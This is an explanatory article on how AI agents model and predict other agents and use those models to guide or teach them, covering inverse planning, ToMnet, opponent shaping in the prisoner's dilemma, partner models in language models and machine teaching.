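# How AI agents learn models of other agents in order to guide them

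## What does it mean for one agent to model another in order to guide it?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot, a language model with tools or a person. When two agents share a world, each one's results depend partly on what the other does, so it helps to predict the other. In game theory, George Brown described "fictitious play" in 1951, in which each player counts how often the other has made each move and uses those frequencies as a forecast. Chess programmers later tried to exploit the weaknesses of particular opponents, and builders of tutoring systems tried to track what a student had misunderstood. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) gives a definition that covers all of these cases. A model of another agent is a function that takes in part of the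 interaction so far and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal or the general type of its behaviour.

Most agents that model another agent use the model to predict what the other will do and adapt their own behaviour to it. But if the other agent learns from experience, the first agent's actions become part of that experience, so it can choose what to show, say or do based on what the other will learn. An agent that does this is a guide, and the agent it influences is the learner. The guide uses its agent model to make predictions about the learner. A guide that aims for the learner's own success is a teacher, but many guides have other aims. For example, a negotiator may stay firm early on so that the other side learns to expect firmness.

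### Rewards, hidden facts and beliefs

Researchers usually state the problem in the language of reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent finds out through trial and error which actions pay. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and passes to a new state. For a robot in a corridor with a charger at one end, the state is its position, the actions are left and right, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for anything else. The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

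G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the robot has a mild reason to hurry. Since most worlds involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state, which is called partial observability. A robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door may fit several places that require different turns. The standard remedy is a belief, which gives a probability to each state the world might be in. After every observation, the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results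 so that they add up to 1.

The hidden fact can also be inside another agent. Suppose a guide watches someone walk towards two doors and at first thinks both are equally likely to be the destination. People who want the left door step left 80 percent of the time, and people who want the right door step left 20 percent of the time. After one step to the left, the probability that the person wants the left door is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. After a second step to the left, it is 0.94. The guide inferred the goal from two steps and an assumption about how goals produce steps, so the 0.94 is only as reliable as that assumption.

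### Theory of mind in people and in machines

Psychologists call the human version of this ability theory of mind. It is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others, possibly different from one's own, and to use them to explain and predict what others do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff brought the term into use in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. It is called a "theory" because nobody observes another mind directly.

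Researchers disagree about how people model one another. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) sets out the main positions. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work, which they test against experience. According to simulation theory, they run their own reasoning with the other person's beliefs and desires in place of their own, and see what they would do. A program can likewise learn a separate model of other agents from data, or reuse its own decision procedure with a different goal. Reuse takes little effort and needs no data, so Cuzzolin recommends it as the starting point with strangers. But it misleads when the stranger makes decisions in a different way.

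Cuzzolin defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping from agents to models, where each model turns a description of the scene into "insights" about the intentions, likely behaviour and feelings of the agent in it. Working systems are much narrower. The one in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) plays Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and outputs a probability for each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the onion pile. Others, including the neural network ToMnet, learn to predict agents purely from watching them behave. *MetaMind* (2026) divides the early work into supervised prediction of behaviour and inverse planning, which infers an agent's goals and beliefs by finding the ones that would make its actions sensible. The two-doors calculation is a small example of inverse planning. Attributing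 a goal, in this engineering sense, means keeping a variable for it that helps with prediction, which does not require deciding whether the other agent has a mind.

### Why a learning partner is a moving target

The usual guarantees for reinforcement learning rest on an assumption called stationarity: the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to the same results. A partner that learns breaks it. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first then reacts to the scissors, and so on. The rules of the game never change, yet the value of playing paper does. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, express the difficulty in one line, where J is an agent's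 expected return, π its own policy and ρₖ the policy of the others after k updates:

J(π, ρₖ) ≠ J(π, ρₖ₊₁)

The agent has done nothing different, and its prospects have changed anyway.

The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that this drift comes from the structured learning process of the other agents, though it can look like noise to the agent. The agent can therefore model that process and, within limits, influence it, whereas it could only average over noise.

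*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) ranks the ways of coping with other agents' changing behaviour by sophistication. The crudest algorithms ignore the change. Others forget old data to keep up with recent behaviour, prepare for a known set of opponents, or learn a model of the opponent and revise it when the opponent switches strategy. The most sophisticated agents assume that the opponent is modelling them in return, and the survey uses "theory of mind" only for these, a narrower use than psychologists make of the term. The survey also defines what an agent needs in order to guide another rather than just cope with its changes. This is a "policy generating function", which maps the history an agent has observed to the policy it now follows. An agent with fixed habits follows the same policy whatever happens, but a learner's policy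 depends on its history, which includes the guide's own actions.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

One small game recurs throughout this field. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
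|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two sensible players therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. Repetition changes the game because players can react to each other's earlier moves. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so each gets −1 every round.

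The best way to play now depends on the opponent. Against a player who always defects, the best response, meaning the policy that earns the most against that opponent, is to defect. Against tit-for-tat, it is to cooperate, provided future rewards matter enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used in their experiments on this game, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat has a return of −25 and steady defection −48. But when they paired naive learners, agents that learn by trial and error to improve their own reward and treat everyone else as a fixed part of the environment, the pairs typically ended up defecting, with rewards close to −2 per round.

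### The guide's problem in one formula

A guide wants the actions or messages a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on that

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ], where bₜ ~ π̂(sₜ, zₜ) and zₜ₊₁ ~ F̂(zₜ, oₜ)

Here s is the state of the world, b is the learner's action and R is whatever the guide cares about, which for a teacher is the learner's success. The letter z stands for everything inside the learner that drives its behaviour, such as its knowledge, current strategy or network weights, and o is what the learner experiences at that step, including what the guide just did. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". A hat marks a guess, and the guide uses π̂ to predict how a learner in condition z will act and F̂ to predict how an experience will change z. The expectation E averages over both predictions.

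F̂ is the part of the formula specific to guiding. If the guide's actions could not affect z, the formula would describe an ordinary search for a best response to a partner that may change, but not because of the guide. The guide cannot see z, so it has to act on a belief about it, and the exact solution of such partially observable problems is, in the words of *Reinforcement Learning*, "wildly intractable". Usable methods therefore simplify the problem by looking only a few steps ahead, representing z with a few numbers, or allowing only a short list of possible learners. Foerster and colleagues' agent looks one step ahead by maximising V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where θ¹ and θ² are the numbers that fix the two policies, V¹ is the agent's own expected return, and Δθ² is the change that the opponent is about to make to its policy.

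The prisoner's dilemma shows what a guide can gain or lose by acting on a model of how a learner will change. If the learner currently defects every time, the best response to its present policy is to defect too, for a return of −50. But suppose the guide's model predicts that ten rounds of tit-for-tat will lead the learner to cooperate from then on. The guide loses 3 in the first round and 2 in each of the next nine, benefits from one round in which the learner cooperates while the guide is still copying its last defection, and gets −1 in every later round. The return is about −34. If the model is wrong and the learner never changes, tit-for-tat returns −51, one point worse than always defecting. With these payoffs, the guide should try tit-for-tat even if it gives its model only a 6 percent chance of being right. Other payoffs could easily make defecting the better choice.

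This example involves three abilities: predicting the other agent, responding well to the prediction, and changing the other agent. They are easy to confuse, but in practice an agent can be better at one than another. Riemer and colleagues, in *Position* (2024), call the first "literal" and the second "functional" theory of mind, and argue from tests on large language models that neither implies the other. One model they trained responded well to its partners but predicted them less accurately than its actions would suggest. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the more familiar failure, in which a model does not act on the predictions it states.

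The difference between responding to another agent and changing it is subtler. Foerster and colleagues explain it by comparing their method with an earlier one by Zhang and Lesser, which also predicts the opponent's next update, Δθ², and learns a best response to the result. The earlier method treats Δθ² as a constant in the expression V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), while Foerster and colleagues treat it as a function of θ¹. Their agent can therefore account for how its own behavior would change what the opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is an ally.

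### What the guide models, and how its influence travels

Methods differ in what they put into the agent model.

| What the guide models | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What will the other do next? | A car's software predicts that the driver ahead will brake |
| Goals | What is the other trying to bring about? | A household robot infers that someone is laying the table |
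| Knowledge and beliefs | What does the other take to be true? | A tutor infers that a pupil thinks multiplying always makes numbers bigger |
| Learning rule | How will the other behave after this experience? | A player expects its opponent to repeat whatever paid last time |

A model of another agent's actions alone is enough to respond to that agent. Changing the agent requires some version of the last row, though it can be implicit. For example, suppose a guide models only a person's goals and beliefs, and tells them on their way to a café that it is closed. The guide still assumes a simple learning rule, which is that the person will believe the message and replan.

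The other way to sort the methods is by the channel the guide uses to reach the learner. A demonstration shows the learner how to do something, or what a good result looks like, and works to the extent that the learner draws the intended lesson. A message usually takes less effort, but it needs a shared language and some trust. Ordinary actions within the task need neither, and they are the only channel tit-for-tat uses. To use them, the guide gives up some of its own score in the task, as with the three points lost in the first round above.

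A guide can also add to the learner's rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the guide promises the learner slightly more than one point each time it cooperates, cooperation becomes the learner's better choice even in a single round, whatever the guide plays. The learner's switch is worth two points to the guide, so even a purely selfish guide would make the offer if the rules allow payments and the learner believes the promise.

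An action can gather information about another agent as well as influence it. Cuzzolin describes a friend who taps nervously on the table and may be either bored with the conversation or worried about something. A careful question would settle which, but it would also change the situation by letting the friend know that someone noticed the tapping.

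## How can an agent learn to predict another from its behaviour?

Before a guide can influence a learner, it has to predict what the learner will do. Researchers use two main methods. One is inverse planning, which relies on the other agent being roughly rational. The other is training a neural network to find regularities in agents' behaviour. Inverse planning needs little data about the other agent but a lot of computation for each prediction. A neural network predicts quickly once trained, but it needs training data from a large number of agents and can go wrong with an agent unlike any of them.

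### Working back from actions to goals

Planning starts with a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning runs in the opposite direction by means of Bayes' rule, which *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) writes as

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The formula uses the sign ∝, "is proportional to", because it leaves out the final rescaling. P(goal) is the probability of each goal before the agent has done anything. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, gives nearby goals a higher starting probability.

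The likelihood, P(action | goal), is harder to obtain. The two-doors example used an assumed figure of 80 percent for a step towards the person's door. An inverse planner calculates the figure by working out how the agent would plan for each goal. It has to assume that the agent plans sensibly, because a foolish enough agent might take almost any action in pursuit of almost any goal. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) calls this assumption the "principle of rationality".

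Real agents make mistakes, so the usual formula allows every action but makes costly ones rare:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β C(s, a, g)) / Σₐ′ exp(−β C(s, a′, g))

Here C(s, a, g) is the total cost of reaching goal g from state s if the agent starts with action a and then continues as well as possible. The sum runs over all available actions. The inverse temperature, β, sets how rational the agent is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the lowest-cost route. Researchers call such an agent Boltzmann-rational because the formula comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's physics.

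Suppose that a step towards the wrong door adds two steps to a person's route, one out and one back. The 80 percent figure then means a β of about 0.7. If β were 2, the person would step the right way 98 percent of the time, and if it were 0.1, only 55 percent. An observer who starts out undecided and sees one step to the left would therefore be 98 percent sure that the person wants the left door if it assumed a β of 2, but only 55 percent sure if it assumed 0.1. So a wrong value of β makes the observer too sure or not sure enough, even if the rest of the model is right.

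Inverse planning can also infer beliefs. Someone who goes to an empty cupboard to get a cup is acting sensibly if they think there is a cup in it. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) calculates the cost of each plan from the state the agent believes it is in, and then infers the goal g and the sequence of beliefs b together:

P(g, b₀…b_T | a₁…a_T) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

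The sum covers every sequence of states the world might have gone through, and Π multiplies the terms for all the time steps. At each step, the observer considers how likely the action was given what the agent believed and wanted, how the action changed the world, and what the agent then came to believe. Often several combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour. The person at the cupboard might want a cup and expect cups there, or want a plate and expect plates.

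The Boltzmann formula treats each mistake as a separate slip in a single action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that it therefore fails to account for mistaken plans or goals, which can persist over many actions. For example, someone who has forgotten that a door is locked will walk all the way to it, and every step is right for the plan they have.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models an agent that plans a limited way ahead, acts, and then plans again. The observer keeps a collection of possible goals and partial plans, and extends the plans only as it sees new actions, so it doesn't have to solve the whole planning problem for every goal. It inferred goals more accurately than the Boltzmann-based methods tested, and could do so even when the agent failed or had to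 turn back.

### ToMnet: learning from a population

An inverse planner is limited by the model of planning that its designers gave it. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) left out most of that model and trained a neural network, ToMnet, on a series of agents, predicting each one's behaviour from a few samples. This is an example of meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. The aim was for ToMnet to get better at predicting new agents.

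One of ToMnet's three parts, the character net, turns each of the agent's past episodes (earlier runs in other mazes) into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The result, e_char, describes what stays the same about the agent, such as which object it prefers.

The mental state net processes e_char and what the agent has done so far in the current episode. Its output, e_mental, describes the agent's current state, which may depend on what the agent has already seen in this maze. The experiments with the simplest agents did not use this net, because those agents had no changing inner state to infer.

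The prediction net combines e_char and e_mental with the current state of the maze. It gives a probability for each next action, a probability that the agent will end up taking each object, and a map of where the agent is likely to spend its time. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three parts together. For actions, they minimised

−log π̂(aₜ | xₜ, e_char, e_mental)

where xₜ is the state of the maze and aₜ is what the agent actually did. This loss is small when the network gave the true action a high probability. Over the course of training, the network's weights come to hold what the agents have in common, while e_char and e_mental hold what is particular to one of them.

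In their simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents for which they could calculate the ideal prediction. Each agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid by choosing at random among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay), with its own fixed probabilities. They drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities. Its parameter α controls how even the probabilities are. With α = 0.01, nearly every agent repeats a single action, and with α = 3, most agents use all five. They called the agents with a given α a "species" and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each.

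An ideal Bayesian observer that has the right α, and has seen an agent take some action n times out of N, gives that action the probability

(n + α) / (N + 5α)

Before any observation, the probability of a step to the left is 20 percent. After one step to the left, the probability of another is 96 percent if α = 0.01, but only 25 percent if α = 3. ToMnet learned to approximate these ideal predictions without being given the formula.

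A ToMnet trained on one species predicted less accurately when the agents came from another. This follows from the formula, because an observer adapted to α = 0.01 would give a second step to the left a probability of 96 percent, when the correct figure for the new species is 25 percent. A ToMnet trained on both species learned to allow for either.

The next agents had goals. Each strongly preferred one of four objects, received a small penalty for every move and planned its route perfectly. ToMnet could predict from one past episode which object an agent would go for in a new maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, so these agents usually took the closest object. If an agent had gone a long way for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again. If it had taken the nearest object, which could reflect either a preference for that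 object or a large movement penalty, ToMnet predicted that it would go for something nearby.

A harder test used neural network agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and others had both sight and memory. On 120 agents it had not trained on, ToMnet's average loss for actions was 0.73, which corresponds to a typical probability of 48 percent for the action the agent took. A version without the character and mental state nets had a loss of 1.12, or 33 percent. When Rabinowitz and colleagues swapped in the e_char of a different agent, the loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than the 1.61 that results from giving all five actions equal probability.

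### Does ToMnet understand false beliefs?

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story about two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that beliefs can be false will predict that Sally looks for it in the basket when she returns.

In the maze version, an agent had to visit a marked square before fetching its preferred object. When it reached the square, there was a 10 percent chance that the objects would swap places. The agents could see only a 5-by-5 area around them. If the swap happened within that area, they usually changed course, but if it happened further away, they continued towards the object's old position. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including swaps the agents could not see. It still predicted that the agents would go to the old position after a distant swap, although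 its predictions changed less sharply at the limit of their vision than their behaviour did. The results were much the same when its training data contained no swaps.

A rule that agents ignore distant events might explain this without any notion of belief, but ToMnet did not just learn one fixed distance. In a further experiment, the agents had different ranges of vision, and ToMnet inferred from an agent's past behaviour which swaps would affect that agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version to state what each agent believed about the objects' locations. This training required the correct answers, which they got by training the agents to report their own beliefs. They acknowledge that such reports are much harder to get in the real world.

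ToMnet only observes, so its predictions can't affect the agent in the maze, and nothing in its training teaches it which predictions matter for a decision. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent that had to act on what another agent could see. They based the task on experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees took food that a dominant one could not see. Their agent gained 1,000 points of reward for taking food hidden from the dominant agent and lost 1,000 for taking food the dominant agent could see. The most successful version took the food in 93 percent of the cases where it was safe and left it alone in 99 percent of the cases where it was not.

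This version saw the world from its own position. In a separate test without movement, a map-like view had made it easier to learn whether the dominant agent could see the food, but agents with that view learned the full task much less well because they also had to turn what they saw into movements.

### Putting the model inside an acting agent

One way to use an agent model is to feed information about the opponent directly into the network that chooses actions. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) did this for a simple soccer game on a 6-by-9 grid, in which the opponent played either offensively or defensively, chosen at random each time. The paper's system, DRON, received statistics about the opponent, such as how often it had made each kind of move and how often it had lost the ball.

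DRON estimates the Q-value of each action, which is the return the agent can expect after taking it. The simpler version joins the opponent statistics to the description of the game and passes both to one network. The other version, a "mixture of experts", has several networks that each estimate the Q-values, and combines them:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The weights wᵢ depend on the opponent statistics, so different experts can specialise in different styles of play. He He and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary networks that had no separate opponent model.

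| Agent | Average reward against attacker | Average reward against defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained only against attacker | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Ordinary network, trained only against defender | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary network, trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, joined inputs | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

DRON's gain came entirely from games against the attacker. The ordinary network did worse in those games because it had to prepare for both opponents, and DRON recovered most of that loss. DRON learned from the game's rewards which statistics were useful, so it did not have to predict anything about the opponent explicitly. When He and colleagues also trained it to predict the opponent's action or style, the simpler version of DRON improved slightly, but the mixture version did not.

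In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) had their agent infer another player's goal with the same network it used to choose its own actions. They describe the idea as the question "what would be my goal if I had acted as the other player had?" The network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its current guess about the other player's goal, and gives a probability for each action. The agent improves its guess by running the network from the other player's position, with the two goals exchanged, and adjusting the guess in ten small steps to make the other player's last action more probable. This is inverse planning with the agent's own policy in place of a hand-written planner.

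In one of their games, two players collect coins of three colours. Each player has a colour assigned to it but does not know the other's. Both receive the same reward:

R = (coins of the first player's colour)² + (coins of the second player's colour)² − (coins of the remaining colour)²

There are four coins of each colour, so the best possible result is 32. A player that cannot work out its partner's colour does not know which of the other coins to avoid. Agents that inferred their partner's goal earned more than both agents with no partner model and agents that used a separate network to predict the partner's actions. But the setting helped them, because the possible goals were on a short fixed list and both players had learned by the same method, which made each player's own policy a reasonable guide to the other's.

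These methods need to observe the other agent during play. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removed that requirement with a method called LIAM. An encoder compresses only the agent's own observations and past actions into a latent strategy, a short numerical summary of how the other agent is behaving. During training, a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the other agent's observations and actions from this summary. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and the policy uses the summary directly.

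LIAM can work because the other agent's behaviour affects what the learning agent observes. If a teammate in another room keeps sending ingredients through a hatch, for example, the agent can infer a good deal about what the teammate is doing. Later encoders also work from the agent's own observations. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) lists CLAM, which learns by comparing examples, and TransAM, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

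### Choosing what to predict

Each of these designs fixes in advance what the model should capture about the other agent. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next move matters, but in chess, a good player also has to consider positions many moves ahead. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes this choice depend on the task. Its system, MIX, has four encoders that all work from the agent's own observations and actions. They learn to predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently sees, a future state of the game, and the agent's own future rewards.

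The last of these helps to model an opponent because an agent's rewards depend on what its opponent does. The encoder learns to produce a summary that matches the rewards that followed more closely than it matches rewards from other moments in the training data. To check that the encoder was learning about the opponent, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the opponent from the summary, and its accuracy was well above chance.

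A further network weights the four summaries and combines them into one. It learns together with the policy, so it can give more weight to whichever summaries help the agent get more reward. The weights differed considerably between games. Future rewards had the most influence in two of the four games tested. In a simplified form of poker, where the opponent's hidden card is crucial, the encoders for the opponent's observations and for future states mattered more.

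MIX matched or beat the other methods almost everywhere, and its lead was clearest in a football game with six opponents. LIAM did about as well as MIX in poker but fell behind in games with more complicated rewards. A method that predicted only future states did well in a food-gathering game but was less competitive in the football game, although agents could see everything in both. In one version of a chase game with limited vision, that method did worse than an agent with no opponent model. Each of MIX's encoders, used alone, performed poorly in at least one game.

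MIX scored lower and less consistently against opponents that were not in its training, but it usually still did at least as well as the other methods. All of these opponents followed a fixed policy, whereas a guide has to deal with an agent that learns.

### Adapting to unfamiliar partners

In cooperative games, a partner can be competent and still hard to work with. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates this with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, and Bob has to guess the number. Two agents that train together will agree on a code, but another pair may well settle on a different one. When Bob is paired with a new Alice, he has to work out her code from the numbers revealed after each round.

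The common solution is to train one agent with a large group of partners, so that it learns a best response to the group as a whole. Such an agent often settles for a compromise that works tolerably with everyone. The 2026 system instead trains several specialists and chooses between them during play. It starts by sorting the training partners into clusters according to how well they can stand in for one another. For two pairs of agents, A and B, that trained separately, the similarity is

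s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

where J is the score of the two agents in brackets when they play together. A value near 1 means that the pairs can exchange members at little cost. The system then trains one specialist for each cluster.

To choose a specialist, the system uses networks that predict the partner's intentions from a list of 44. Each cluster has its own network, and a general network is trained on all the clusters. With a new partner, the system compares the general network's predictions with those of each cluster's network, and picks the specialist for the cluster whose network agrees best. It has to start with a random choice, but can switch as it sees more of the partner.

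In the cooking game Overcooked, this system scored at least as well as the single generalist in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the most difficult kitchen, both approaches improved with more training partners, but the specialists improved more. Shorter lists of intentions worked nearly as well as the full one. The strangers in these tests were new individuals trained by the same method as the familiar partners, or new members of a known species in ToMnet's terms, so the tests don't show how well the system would work with a person.

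### Partner models inside language models

A language model can write down a prediction of what its partner will do, but a sentence tends to describe only one possibility when several are still open. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model with openly available weights, to represent its partner with ten vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words.

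During training, two copies of the model play together, and the partner writes out its reasoning before it acts. ToM2Vec takes the partner's internal activations at ten points in this text. The other copy cannot see the text or the partner's private information, but has to produce ten vectors of its own that match. The loss is

L = 1 − (1/10) Σₖ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)

where ẑₖ is the predicted vector and zₖ the real one. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect match gives a loss of zero. The training makes no use of game scores. In actual play, the model first generates its ten vectors and then reasons and acts with them as part of its input.

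Sivakumaran and colleagues compared ToM2Vec with the untrained model and with a version that they had trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words.

| Task | Untrained | Trained to use words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Negotiation, successful deals | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| Decrypto, wins when decoding a teammate's clues | 10.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
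| Hanabi, a cooperative card game, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |

The evidence that vectors work better than words comes mainly from Overcooked. In Decrypto and Hanabi, ToM2Vec beat both the untrained model and the version that used words, but only its lead over the untrained model was statistically significant. The improvement in negotiation could be chance, since there were only 100 games and none of the comparisons reached significance. Even in Overcooked, ToM2Vec left room for improvement. When Sivakumaran and colleagues told the untrained model what its partner was about to do and why, its average score rose to 117.7, a gain about twice as large as ToM2Vec's.

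Another test measured whether the vectors were related to the partner's mind. ToM2Vec correctly answered 64 percent of questions about the partner's next action, compared with 55 percent for the untrained model. It correctly answered 52 percent of questions about what the partner thought the model itself was trying to do, compared with 42 percent for the untrained model. Random guessing would give 17 percent on both.

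Another test resembled the two-doors example. The partner started halfway between the onions and the dishes, so ToM2Vec at first had no evidence of which it wanted. As the partner walked towards the dishes, the model assigned a higher probability to reasoning about dishes and a lower one to reasoning about onions.

During training, ToM2Vec needs the partner's written reasoning, and the two copies must start from the same model so that their vectors are comparable. Neither condition applies after training. In Overcooked, a model trained with ToM2Vec scored 17 points more on average than the untrained model when each played with GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model that was not used in training.

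## How does a teacher use its model of a learner to choose what to show?

A teacher can use its model of a learner to predict what the learner would do after seeing each thing it could show, then pick the one with the best predicted result. The quality of the choice depends on how well the teacher knows the learner. The easiest case to analyse is one in which the teacher knows the learner completely.

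### Machine teaching

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training data so that a learner learns a particular thing. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold are labelled "no", and the rest are labelled "yes". To locate the threshold to within 0.001, a learner that receives random labelled numbers needs about 1,000 of them. A learner that chooses which numbers to ask about needs only about 10, because each answer rules out half of the remaining range. A teacher that knows the threshold needs only two examples, a "no" just below it and a "yes" just above.

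In general, the teacher looks for the training data D that minimises

TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

Here θ̂ is what the learner concludes from the data. The teaching risk measures how far this is from what the teacher wants, the teaching cost might be the number of examples, and η sets how much the cost matters. MachineLearning(D) corresponds to F̂ in the guide's formula, since both predict how an experience will change the learner.

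A teacher that already has the answer still has to choose examples, because it may be unable to give the learner that answer directly. A geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock can't copy that skill into a student's head, and can only choose which rocks to show. The formula also covers attackers. Someone who sends a spam filter specially written emails, so that it learns to let certain spam through, is solving the same problem with a different target.

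The best examples depend on how the learner learns. Suppose the teacher wants to convey that y = θx with θ = 1. If the learner fits a line through the data in the ordinary way, one true point is enough, such as x = 1, y = 1. But many systems use ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero so as not to overreact to noise. From a single point, a ridge learner concludes that

θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ)

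where λ is the strength of the pull. With λ = 1, the true point teaches it a slope of 1/2. The teacher has to show x = 1, y = 2 instead, which is not on the line at all, and the learner then arrives at the correct slope of 1. If the teacher has misjudged the learner and λ is really 2, the same point teaches a slope of 2/3.

A teacher that is unsure of λ can alternate between teaching and testing, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. To test, it asks the learner for a prediction and uses the answer to improve its estimate of λ. Teaching a whole class is harder because every learner gets the same examples, and usually no set teaches all of them perfectly. The teacher then has to choose between the best average result and the best result for the worst-off learner.

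### Showing a task and just doing it

A demonstration is a set of training data made of actions. The learner watches and infers what the demonstrator is after, much as an inverse planner does, so a teacher can choose its actions for the conclusions they will produce. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first published in 2016, describe such a teacher with the formula

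P_show(j | R) ∝ P_observer(R | j)^α

where j is a sequence of actions and R is the reward function that the teacher wants to convey. P_observer(R | j) is the probability that an observer would give R after watching j, if it took the demonstrator to be simply doing the task. With α = 0 the teacher picks demonstrations at random, and as α grows it concentrates on the most informative one.

The formula favours examples that rule out other explanations. A student shown 2, 2, 2 as examples of even numbers may well conclude that "even number" means the number 2, whereas 2, 18, 202 would rule that out.

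Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach this way. In their first experiment, 59 participants moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Participants could reach one of these goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first could also lead to the goal in the lower right corner, so going up first was more informative. Some participants only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. Those who were showing took the informative route an average of 1.82 times per goal, compared with 1.05 for the others.

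A second experiment used coloured tiles, some safe and some that made participants lose points. Participants who knew that another person would learn from their path made detours across every safe colour and sometimes went back and forth between two of them. The detours did not help them reach the end, but a standard algorithm for inferring rewards learned more accurately from these paths than from efficient ones, even though it assumed that the demonstrators were only doing the task.

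### A teacher that watches the learner first

The teacher in this formula assumes the same observer for every learner. People adapt more to the learner. In an experiment on children teaching children, the teachers demonstrated everything a toy could do if they had not seen the other child play with a similar one, but only part of it if they had. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built an artificial teacher that adapts in a similar way.

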